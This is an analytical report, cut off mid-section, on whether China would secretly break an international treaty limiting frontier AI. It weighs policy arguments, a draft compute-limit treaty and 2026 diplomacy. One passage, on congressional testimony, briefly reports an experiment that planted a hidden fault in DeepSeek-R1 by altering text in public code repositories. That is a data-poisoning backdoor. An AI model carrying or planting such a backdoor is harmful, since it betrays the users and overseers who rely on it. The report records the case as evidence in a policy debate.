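# Would China run a secret AGI project under an international agreement? The claims and their evidence

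## What is claimed, and what kind of agreement it concerns

American strategists, former officials and witnesses before Congress often claim that China would sign an international limit on advanced AI and then go on building it in secret. If they are right, American companies would stop under such an agreement while Chinese laboratories continued, and the United States would fall behind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

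The AI at issue is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human experts at nearly all cognitive work, or superintelligence, which might follow AGI and would far exceed any expert. Frontier development is training and research aimed at AI more capable than any existing AI. A covert project is frontier development that a government runs or knowingly shelters while hiding it from other governments.

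### Four statements that people run together

People who warn about Chinese cheating often have several different things in mind:

1. China is trying to build AGI.
2. China would refuse a limit.
3. China would accept a limit and secretly break it.
4. Other countries could not detect the breach.

Only the third statement is the claim this report examines, and any one of the four could be true while the other three are false. For example, China might badly want AGI but expect an American company to build it first, and so sign a mutual limit to prevent that, let inspectors into its data centres, and comply. China would then be trying to build AGI, but the other three statements would be false.

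Beijing could also reject the limit without having an AGI programme, because it sees the proposal as an American attempt to stay ahead. This motive is realistic, as Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, attributes roughly this view of slowdown proposals to the Chinese government in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

China could also secretly breach an agreement without pursuing AGI. For example, it could sign a limit on all large training runs and then have its army train a hacking model above the limit, and American intelligence might find the site within months. China could also sign and comply even if a breach would be undetectable. That would be a weakness of the inspections, which would miss an American project just as easily.

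A strategist who cites Beijing's hostility to slowdowns gives a reason to expect no agreement, rather than a secretly broken one, because a government cannot break a limit it has refused to accept. The usual policy conclusion, that Washington should not sign, requires both that China intends to cheat and that the cheating stays hidden until it is too late to respond. If American agencies caught it early, the United States could resume its own work, having lost some months. Half of the dispute is therefore about verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement.

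### A draft treaty to hold in mind

Whether China would break a promise depends a good deal on what it had promised. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers want to halt work towards superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe, and they have written out a full draft treaty. Its limits rest on compute, the processing power that goes into training an AI, which they count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The main terms are these:

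- Governments ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and inspectors monitor them.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP are free.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)
- Governments also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or that would undermine the checking.

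The ceiling is low enough that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B again would be illegal. By the figures that Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They chose a cautious ceiling because, they argue, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and a ceiling set too high could do enormous harm. Governments could change the thresholds during negotiations or after the treaty takes effect. Existing models would stay in use.

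The limit on chips reinforces the limit on training. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and half of that is useful work, sixteen of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Repeating DeepSeek-R1's training in three months would take about a thousand H100s. So a government could technically break this treaty with a fairly small hidden site, but a serious attempt at AGI by present methods would need much more hardware.

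The ban on research is the most intrusive term, and the authors concede that such bans are normally a bad idea. They argue that a treaty that capped compute but allowed research would gradually stop limiting anything, because better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which would be below the monitored level. A single invention can speed this up. The authors cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

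The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the treaty, and each would keep independent means of checking the other. The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government wants this now, and they list covert state projects inside member countries among the ways the treaty could fail. They expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips.

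### What counts as cheating

Cheating here means secretly breaking a commitment one has accepted. Several other kinds of conduct could also destroy an agreement, but they need different remedies.

Refusal is the simplest. A China that never signs the MIRI draft and trains a model at 10²⁶ FLOP has deceived nobody.

Open withdrawal or open defiance is also different from a secret project. Beijing might announce that the treaty no longer serves its interests and start training the next day. Scher and colleagues treat such cases separately because better detection doesn't help against a violation that a country announces. For those cases they rely on export controls (rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools), sanctions and, as a last resort, unspecified "other means" to disrupt the work.

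A country that exploits loopholes complies with the agreement's text but defeats its purpose. A laboratory could train a series of approved models at 9 × 10²³ FLOP and get more capability out of each one. It could also turn to methods that need little compute. The draft tries to close these gaps by allowing only approved techniques in monitored runs, but it acknowledges that an approach outside today's deep learning might get round the whole scheme. If Americans felt tricked by such a manoeuvre, their complaint would be about how the agreement was drafted.

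The hard case is a Chinese firm that runs a forbidden training job without telling any official. China would have failed to police its own territory, and other parties could fairly hold it responsible, but the breach would not be evidence that its leaders had decided to deceive anyone. If officials learn of the job and protect it, it becomes a covert project. The two cases look much alike from outside, and cases in which officials deliberately avoid finding out fall somewhere in between. Anyone accusing China of cheating therefore needs some evidence about who knew, as well as evidence that the training took place.

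### Looser proposals: pacing and parallel work

The proposals that drew the most attention in 2026 ask for far less than the MIRI draft. By mid-September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, had called for slowing development, or in their phrase, to "pace the frontier". The idea has no agreed numerical threshold, so it would be hard to tell whether China had broken an agreement or just disagreed about what pace is prudent.

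It also matters whose restraint the slowdown depends on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the United States and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", because the lead would give them room to slow down. A slowdown that relies on a lead does not need a promise from China, so China could not undo it by cheating, only by narrowing that lead. China's foreign ministry objected, according to CBS News, that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI.

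Some China specialists would drop the idea of a joint limit. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that a coordinated slowdown or a grand agreement is the right way to approach Chinese firms and officials. She would start with shared cybersecurity practice, joint work against terrorist misuse, and low-level technical talks between the governments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Neither country could cheat, because neither would have promised anything, but neither would get any assurance from the other.

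The stricter proposals are meant to assure each country that the other is complying. Alex Capri, who lectures at the National University of Singapore, has described the two countries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma in which both would be safer with restraint, but each speeds up for fear that the other will. In that situation, neither can rely much on the other's unverified promise. The dilemma's incentives are enough to explain the temptation to defect, without reference to China's political system.

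### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have no binding agreement to limit AI development, and neither government is publicly seeking one. They do have a dialogue and an outline for a hotline.

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two governments would hold formal talks on AI governance, the South China Morning Post reported. The White House did not confirm this until September, when Xi Jinping came to Washington on a state visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the two governments' texts, which nearly match. In both, the governments announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, which is the Trump administration's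 name for AI in general, not for AI that surpasses human experts. An American official who mentions talks on superintelligence may therefore be referring to systems such as chatbots.

In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Jeffrey Prescott (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment sharply criticized the result. He wrote that the presidents' meeting added no detail to what their officials had already announced, and that the hotline might amount to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice premier picking up their phones. Two days before the state dinner, Trump had told the United Nations that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. After the dinner, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

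The incident channel, if it ever works, would cover accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A government could abuse the channel by withholding a report, but that is very different from hiding an AGI project. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

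The US and China met again in November but agreed to no limits on AI. Bessent said in a speech that work on the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state agency. It is unclear from his remarks whether the delegations had held their November session. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, over Chinese objections. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

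After returning home, Bessent made the larger claim that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control but names no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even a strict version would leave both countries free to train any AI system they like, because the understanding concerns who orders a strike.

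On the same trip, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposes any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, and that the United States would not let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The commitments with dates are domestic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the White House and six American companies set deadlines for outside auditors and internal controls, the latest at the end of January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

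### Three grounds for a forecast

China has not accepted any limit on frontier AI development, so it has had no opportunity to violate one. The claim that it would cheat is therefore a forecast, and people who make it can draw on three kinds of support.

The argument from regime type is that China would cheat because it is a one-party state without independent courts or press. At most, this could show that Chinese leaders would find a covert project easier to hide than American leaders would, and would face weaker consequences at home if it were exposed. Those are reasons to think they could cheat, but whether they would want to depends on what they expect to gain, which the political system alone does not determine. The argument can also be tested, because if one-party rule were enough to produce cheating, we would expect China to have cheated on most of the agreements it has signed.

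The argument from precedent looks at how China has kept or broken earlier commitments. A record that counts kept promises as carefully as broken ones could show roughly how often Beijing defects and give some idea of the conditions under which it does, but it can't give certainty about a new case. Its weight depends on how closely the old agreements resemble an AI treaty in what was at stake, how clear the obligations were, and how well others could check compliance.

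Direct evidence means documents, images, intelligence findings or testimony about an actual hidden AI project or a plan for one. Only this kind of evidence could establish a particular fact about Chinese AI. But if a secret laboratory were discovered today, China would not have broken any promise on frontier development, because it has made none. The discovery would show that Beijing wants advanced AI and can conceal work on it, which would make later cheating more plausible. Only something like a plan to sign a limit and evade it would bear directly on cheating. Failure to find a project is informative only to the extent that a real one would probably have been discovered. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet in any country, though they offer no evidence for this. They warn that this may change as governments recognize how superintelligence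 would affect the balance of power.

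## Who says China would cheat, and on what grounds

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that "Beijing intends to cheat." Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia defence think tank that published the article in July 2026. Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Other well-known warnings are less direct. Many concern stolen technology or a race to AGI, and some that do discuss agreements mainly predict that China would refuse one.

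### The argument that Beijing would sign in order to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg cite no source for that sentence or for anything else in its paragraph, but they support it with an argument about law. They write that the rule of law backs treaties in the United States and allied countries, so American companies would more or less obey an AI limit. In China, they say, members of the Communist Party would make sure that nobody obeyed it. They argue that the Chinese government understands this difference and would therefore welcome a limit that binds only its rival.

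This argument from regime type, which the next section tests, is weakest at the step about party members. A party that can order officials to ignore a treaty can also order them to carry it out, so its power over them does not show which order it would give. The argument also needs a motive, and Dodge and Hochberg say that China is behind in AI models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. That is plausible, but any country in second place would have the same motive, whatever its system of government.

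They cite Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union under Cold War arms control as precedents. Neither case involves China. Germany is also an odd choice for a warning about secrecy because, as they acknowledge, the other powers knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond. They cite an April 2025 State Department compliance report for Russia's violations, but not for the Soviet Union's.

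Their one charge about China's own record is that it takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its national power to stop other countries from enforcing the rest of the terms. As an example, they cite an article by Robert Atkinson on the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. Even if this is true, resisting enforcement is different from hiding a laboratory.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that other countries could not detect a breach, calling verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. This is a good objection to a treaty that restricts what people do with AI. It is much weaker against the MIRI draft, which limits chips and training runs, so its inspectors would not need to know what a model is for.

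They add that nobody can inspect or cap computing time either. But their own policy depends on governments tracking chips, since they want strict export controls on hardware, on cloud access and even on "the chips already in the wild". They would probably reply that today's controls leak badly, citing examples such as the three men charged in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. The leaks are real, but those cases show how hard it is to follow chips through middlemen in other countries, not how hard it is to inspect declared data centres with the owner's consent. Smuggled chips would matter to a treaty mainly because they could supply an undeclared site.

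According to the article, the AI model Claude largely wrote the part that makes this case against verification, using ideas from a conversation with one of the authors. This makes the case weaker evidence of what arms control specialists think than its publication in a defence journal might suggest, though it doesn't make the case wrong.

In their conclusion, they change the argument again and write that states in general will undermine any framework that limits their ability to improve their relative standing. If so, the United States would undermine it too, and China's political system would explain very little. Yet they also say that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" under Cold War agreements. Both claims can be true only if the American government is also tempted to cheat but its courts, press and Congress stop it. That may well be their view, but they give no examples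 of American institutions blocking a breach.

### McGuire expects refusal first, and compliance under pressure

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire reaches a similar verdict on any deal available today, but he describes conditions under which he would expect China to comply. He wrote the article shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. McGuire led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank.

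His main prediction is that China would not accept meaningful constraints at all. Cheating is his fallback: even if China did agree, he writes, the agreement would be "impossible to verify" and China would be "unlikely to abide by it". Most of the evidence in the article supports the prediction of refusal:

- At the only US-China government talks on AI safety under Biden, in 2024, Washington sent technical experts. Beijing sent diplomats, who complained about export controls.
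- Leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army, China's military, have described arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. They have also argued that Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.
- Chinese leaders have never lived through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. By McGuire's account, American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance before it, and nine months afterwards their governments had signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

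A strategist who thinks arms control is a trap for the weaker side would presumably advise against signing. He might instead advise signing in bad faith, but McGuire does not report anyone saying so. McGuire's only direct reason to expect cheating is that China, he says, has a "poor" record of keeping the arms control commitments it does make. He does not name an agreement that China broke. A later section examines the record.

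McGuire would expect the opposite if China fell further behind the United States. When he wrote, China was about eight months behind, close enough to hope to catch up. He thinks much tighter export controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. Beijing might then see American AI as a serious threat and want an agreement that restrained it, even modestly. China would be "far more likely to comply", because it would fear that the United States, with its superior models, would detect a violation and retaliate.

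In McGuire's account, the same one-party government would cheat or comply depending on how much it could gain and how likely it is to be caught. This forecast is quite different from Dodge and Hochberg's, although all three argue against signing now. It also implies that better detection would make cheating less likely, which can guide policy.

The claim that an agreement is impossible to verify is in some tension with the claim that China fears detection. The most charitable reading is that verification is impossible now but better American AI would make it possible. American intelligence could also deter cheating without proving compliance, because Beijing would only need to think it had a fair chance of being caught. But if a fair chance is enough, it is less clear why an agreement has to wait for a two-year lead, since governments could try to raise the odds of detection in other ways,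 such as inspections.

McGuire's own evidence suggests another problem with his plan. If Chinese strategists already think that arms control locks in the leader's advantage, an agreement offered after a campaign of "maximum pressure" would seem to prove them right. China might sign because it had little choice and then look for a way out. McGuire would answer that if China were two years behind, it could not finish a secret project before the Americans noticed. That depends on how long a covert project would take and how visible it would be, which a later section covers. The United States would also have less reason to limit itself once it was so far ahead, and McGuire concedes that China would have little leverage in such talks.

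### Warnings that leave China's intentions open

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *AI Dialogue with China* the week before the May summit. The paper advises talking to Beijing but signing nothing. It distinguishes a country that leaves a treaty openly from one that stays in, "appearing compliant while continuing to develop in secret". It does not predict that China would cheat in this way.

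Its example of open exit is Japan, which left the naval treaty system in 1934 and began building warships without limits. By then, the United States and Britain had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty. Its example of secret cheating is the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and immediately began a huge secret programme to develop them. South Africa and Iraq also turned out to have had secret biological weapons programmes.

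These cases show that governments do sometimes sign arms agreements and secretly break them, and that the result can be worse than an open exit because the other parties don't know they need to respond. They don't show how often this happens. R Street picked two failures to illustrate a danger, and a fair estimate would also have to count the agreements that countries kept. The cases also can't show that China is more likely to cheat than anyone else. South Africa and Iraq had very different governments from the Soviet Union's, so if anything the examples suggest that weak verification tempts many kinds of state to cheat.

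On verification, R Street argues that AI has no measure comparable to naval tonnage. It says that a model's parameter count (the number of values set by training) is a poor guide to what the model can do, and that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. The point about parameters is fair, and it is one reason to count something else, as the MIRI draft does with chips and training runs. The point about research programmes is harder to answer, because ideas leave little physical trace. The MIRI draft's ban on research would be much harder to police than its limit on chips.

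R Street agrees with McGuire that Beijing sent diplomats without technical training to the earlier talks, and that this greatly limited the discussion. But it points out that the Trump administration put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge of the American side in 2026. If choosing non-technical negotiators is a sign of bad faith, it is a sign of bad faith by both governments. Governments may just give sensitive talks to officials their leaders trust.

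Two other warnings quoted in this debate make a different point. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, warned in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that countries could break out of a treaty on AI. A country could do so openly or in secret, and every party, including the United States, would face the temptation. In September 2026, Dario Amodei worried about Chinese projects that no agreement slows down, so his concern was not about cheating.

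### What witnesses told Congress

Nobody in the transcript of *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that China would sign an agreement on AI and then secretly break it. The transcript covers about an hour and forty minutes on 25 June 2025. The committee's hearings are an obvious place to look for this accusation because its members have little sympathy for Beijing. It has held at least one other hearing on AI, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", on 16 April 2026. The written testimony for that hearing is mostly about theft, smuggling and the competition for chips.

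#### Theft and smuggling

The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said in June 2025 that the party was "not playing fair" and listed stolen intellectual property, chip smuggling, subsidies and surveillance. In April 2026, he called the smuggling of advanced AI chips "a pervasive threat" and described smugglers who went to great lengths to hide their activity (Moolenaar 2026, *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*).

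*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) gives the fullest account of theft. Yusuf Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. His main examples are Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets. He also warns that Chinese operatives could plant hidden faults in American models. As evidence that this is feasible, he cites an experiment in which a lone Western researcher planted such a fault in DeepSeek-R1 by altering text in public code repositories.

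Chip smuggling breaks American export law, which Beijing has never accepted, and distillation breaks private companies' terms of service, but neither breaks a treaty. A hawk could fairly reply that a country which steals what it cannot buy is unlikely to respect a treaty, and that smuggling networks could supply a covert project. The second argument is stronger because it concerns China's ability to cheat rather than its character. But smuggling also shows that Chinese developers still badly want foreign chips, and a covert project that needed them would leave more evidence for investigators to find.

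Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, told the committee that China "will do whatever it takes to close the gap" (*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, 2026). Taken literally, that would include breaking a treaty. He supports the claim with a series of American smuggling prosecutions. The defendants are traders, companies and executives, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. The cases show strong Chinese demand and well-organised sellers. By themselves they do not show that the Chinese government directed the purchases, though Alperovitch also notes that Chinese law can compel any company in the country to help the military and intelligence services.

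He and several committee members support requiring advanced chips to report their location, so that American officials can find diverted ones. If the technology works, it could also help treaty inspectors, though only with chips that have it.

#### Racing to AGI

Other speakers said China is trying to build AGI or superintelligence. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, claimed in June 2025 that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", but he offered no document or intelligence finding to support the claim. His colleague Ritchie Torres spoke of an arms race for superintelligence and wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project.

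Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI policy, recalled watching Xi Jinping's New Year's address in 2018 and seeing *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book on machine learning, on the shelf behind him. Beall took it as a clear sign that the leadership was serious about AI. He may be right, but the book is weak evidence that the leadership is aiming for AGI.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, contradicted this view in April 2026. He told the committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to spread AI through factories, hospitals, laboratories and government services (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). He acknowledged that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI. A later section compares the evidence on Beijing's aims.

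Mahmood came closest to predicting a state project. He argued that as the race intensifies, China might force its companies to pool their chips and researchers, and might nationalise the industry. As early steps, he cites electricity subsidies for data centres, vouchers for computing power, and state ownership of most of SMIC, the country's largest chip foundry. Journalists have reported on these industrial policies, and no agreement forbids them. His argument does not depend on Beijing hiding the project from other governments.

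#### Secrecy about risks

Some testimony was about how little outsiders can see of China's AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the 2025 hearing that American companies publish the dangerous behaviour they find in their own models, but "you won't know about it if it occurs in Chinese models". He wanted American intelligence agencies to have the resources to judge how advanced Chinese systems are. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, said he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI, but he offered no evidence.

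According to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026), André Carson asked whether China would be as careful as Anthropic with a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Alperovitch replied that China already requires researchers to report such flaws to the government before publishing them. That rule is a fair reason to expect China's security services to use a powerful model, but it is weaker evidence that China would cheat on a treaty, because the Chinese government made the rule itself and announced it.

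#### Openness to an agreement

When the 2025 hearing turned to international agreements, several speakers were in favour. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that he was much less worried about whether Americans would follow norms on AI in warfare, and that "the concern is China". This was the nearest anyone came to doubting Chinese compliance, and Moulton concluded from it that the world needs something like a Geneva Convention for AI. Mahnken answered that "we are so far from that at this point", but he cited uncertainty about how AI will develop and did not mention cheating.

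Beall went further towards a deal than anyone else. He wants America to win the commercial and military race with China, but he thinks a separate race towards superintelligence endangers everyone. In his spoken testimony he said there could be room to discuss limits on superintelligence if the two countries could find appropriate ways to verify compliance. He wrote more boldly in his statement on the U.S. House of Representatives website that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He added, "We may need a treaty that channels competition away from mutual destruction", and wrote that with verification "maybe there could be a deal".

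Beall accused the Chinese military of stealing and weaponising American technology, and called China a "hostile" nation. He had also co-founded Gladstone AI, whose 2025 report Mahmood cites for the belief among insiders that foreign states regularly steal the best American models. Yet he did not conclude that an agreement would be worthless. Like McGuire, he thinks Chinese compliance depends on detection, but he is more hopeful that the two countries can arrange it.

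Chan also favoured cooperation, in a more modest form. He suggested common safety protocols and channels for sharing information about suspicious use of AI models, but expected low trust to make even that "a difficult uphill battle".

Anyone who cites these hearings as evidence that China would cheat on an AI agreement is therefore making an inference that most of the witnesses did not make. Several of them might agree with it if asked. But the committee spent its time on export controls, energy and theft, where Congress could act at once, and the United States had no proposed AI treaty for witnesses to argue against.

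### The Commission's "Manhattan Project"

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to study the security effects of trade with China, had already given the idea of an AGI race some official standing. Its first recommendation in November 2024, as Mahmood quotes it, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

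The journalist Garrison Lovely found that the Commission's report gave no evidence that China was itself racing to AGI. This is a serious gap if the reason for an American crash programme is that China already has one. A defender of the recommendation could answer that the United States should want to reach AGI first anyway, because waiting for proof of a Chinese programme might mean starting too late. That position is coherent, but it is about American strategy and doesn't show what China is doing.

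Later officials have described Chinese ambitions more broadly. Mahmood cites the American intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment for the view that the Communist Party hopes to dominate AI by 2030. A country could pursue that goal through robots, cheap models and exports without trying to build a system that matches human experts at everything, so the assessment does not fill the gap in the evidence that Lovely identified.

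The Commission's recommendation also did not claim that China would break an agreement. But an official American body had publicly called for a national race to AGI, and readers in Beijing could have concluded that the United States would not keep an agreement. People in Washington would treat a similar call from China as damning evidence.

### Does Beijing want to sign?

Dodge and Hochberg disagree with McGuire about what Beijing wants, though all three are sceptical of agreements with China. Dodge and Hochberg say China has "a strong preference for international arms control" on AI because Beijing plans to exploit it. McGuire says China "views arms control with extreme skepticism" and would probably reject a serious limit. The two articles came out about two months apart.

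The disagreement is partly about what counts as arms control. As evidence of what China wants, Dodge and Hochberg cite the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025, and his proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. They describe these proposals as covering international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks. A country can support all of that and still reject a cap on training runs. McGuire agrees that Beijing has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety, but he thinks it wants one to get American technology. All three expect China to welcome talks out of self-interest, but they disagree about whether it would accept a binding limit.

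They also disagree about how being behind affects China's incentives. Dodge and Hochberg think a limit would help China because the leader has to slow down, while McGuire thinks China would avoid a limit because it would lose its chance to catch up. Which of them is right depends on the terms. China would benefit from complying with a limit that stopped American companies but let Chinese ones train up to the American level. Under the MIRI draft's much lower ceiling, Chinese companies would have to stop while still behind, so Beijing would have good reason to refuse such a treaty, or to cheat on it if it signed.

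On the evidence so far, McGuire seems closer to the truth. A government planning to exploit a binding limit should be keen to get one, but Beijing is not publicly asking for one, and China's foreign ministry responded coolly to American talk of pacing. This is an imperfect test, because the most prominent pacing proposals came from American executives, and Amodei's was explicitly meant to preserve an American lead. A better test would be an offer of equal limits with strict inspections. If Beijing pressed for the limits but fought the inspections, that would support Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion, though a government might also fight inspections to protect military secrets. If Beijing rejected the whole package, McGuire's prediction would hold.

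The table lists the main statements with the support that each speaker gave.

| Who | Claim | Ground | Source or example given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Hochberg | China would sign and cheat, and nobody could verify compliance | Party stands above the law; China is behind | None for "intends to cheat"; Versailles and Soviet analogies |
| McGuire | China would probably refuse; if it signed now, it would probably not comply | Hope of catching up; little fear of detection | 2024 talks; views of Chinese military strategists; no broken agreement named |
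| R Street Institute | A party could cheat in secret; no prediction about China | Hard verification, cheap defection | Japan's naval exit; Soviet biological weapons |
| Krishnamoorthi, in the House Select Committee on the CCP transcript | China is pushing to dominate AGI | None stated | None |
| Alperovitch | China will do whatever it takes to close the gap | Demand for smuggled chips | US prosecutions |
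| Mahmood | China steals AI technology and may centralise its industry | Shortage of chips and talent | Court case, company reports, state subsidies |
| US-China Commission (2024) | The United States should race to AGI | Competition with China | No evidence of a Chinese AGI race, according to Lovely |
| Beall, in his U.S. House of Representatives statement | A verified deal on superintelligence may be possible | Shared danger | Cuban Missile Crisis analogy |
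| Chan | AGI is not Beijing's goal; some safety cooperation is worthwhile | Policy favours wide use of AI | 2017 AI plan; "AI Plus" initiative |

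## The argument from China's political system

Dodge and Hochberg put the argument from regime type into a few sentences. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Independent courts, a free press and a political opposition make democratic governments keep their treaties.
2. China has no independent courts, free press or legal opposition.
3. China's leaders can therefore order a breach and keep it quiet.
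4. Advanced AI matters so much that they would do it.

If all four claims are true, China would agree to a limit and secretly break it. China lacks these checks, but democratic governments have also kept weapons work secret.

### Do democratic checks keep governments honest?

The best-known evidence that democracies are more reliable partners concerns military alliances. In *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, Gaubatz (1996) found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than both alliances between non-democracies and alliances that mixed the two. People had long worried that democracies would be unreliable partners because voters change their minds, but this result suggests that other features of democracy make up for that.

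The result is hard to apply to an AI treaty. Allies want roughly the same thing, at least for a while, whereas each party to an arms agreement may gain if only the other complies. An alliance can also last for decades without any member having to keep its central promise. Finally, alliances lasted longer only when both members were democracies. If that pattern carried over to a treaty between the United States and China, we would expect the treaty to be less durable than one between two democracies, but we would not know which side was more likely to end it.

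Democracies may also look reliable partly because they promise less, and limited promises are easier to keep. In alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003, democracies allied with each other were more likely to promise only to consult in a crisis, and they put more conditions on their promises to fight.

Research on other kinds of agreement is mixed. Elections make a government answer to voters and lobbies, but whether this helps a treaty depends on what they want. American AI companies that disliked a limit could fund campaigns and sue regulators. Chinese companies would have fewer ways to fight a limit that Xi supported.

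The result closest to arms control concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012), a draft article on nuclear weapons and political systems, cites Miller and Sagan's argument that democracies that join keep this promise more durably. This supports the first premise but isn't conclusive, because many democracies in the treaty also have American protection and so have less need of a bomb.

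Courts can enforce a treaty against companies more easily than against governments. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is strong for American companies, because a judge could punish one that broke a law implementing an AI treaty. But a secret government programme might never come before an ordinary judge, and American courts have been reluctant to interfere in how presidents handle treaties. From 2006 until Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk with the approval of a court that sat in secret. The collection broke no arms treaty, but it shows that a democracy with independent judges can run a large secret programme for years.

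### Democracies that hid weapons work

Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty as a precedent for Chinese cheating, but the evasion began under a democracy. The Weimar Republic (1919–1933) had competitive elections and a free press. The treaty banned Germany from having military aircraft and tanks, but in the 1920s the German army secretly set up a flying school at Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union, and later a tank school near Kazan. Both schools violated the treaty. However, the victors had imposed it on Germany, so Versailles is a poor match for a treaty that China would sign by choice.

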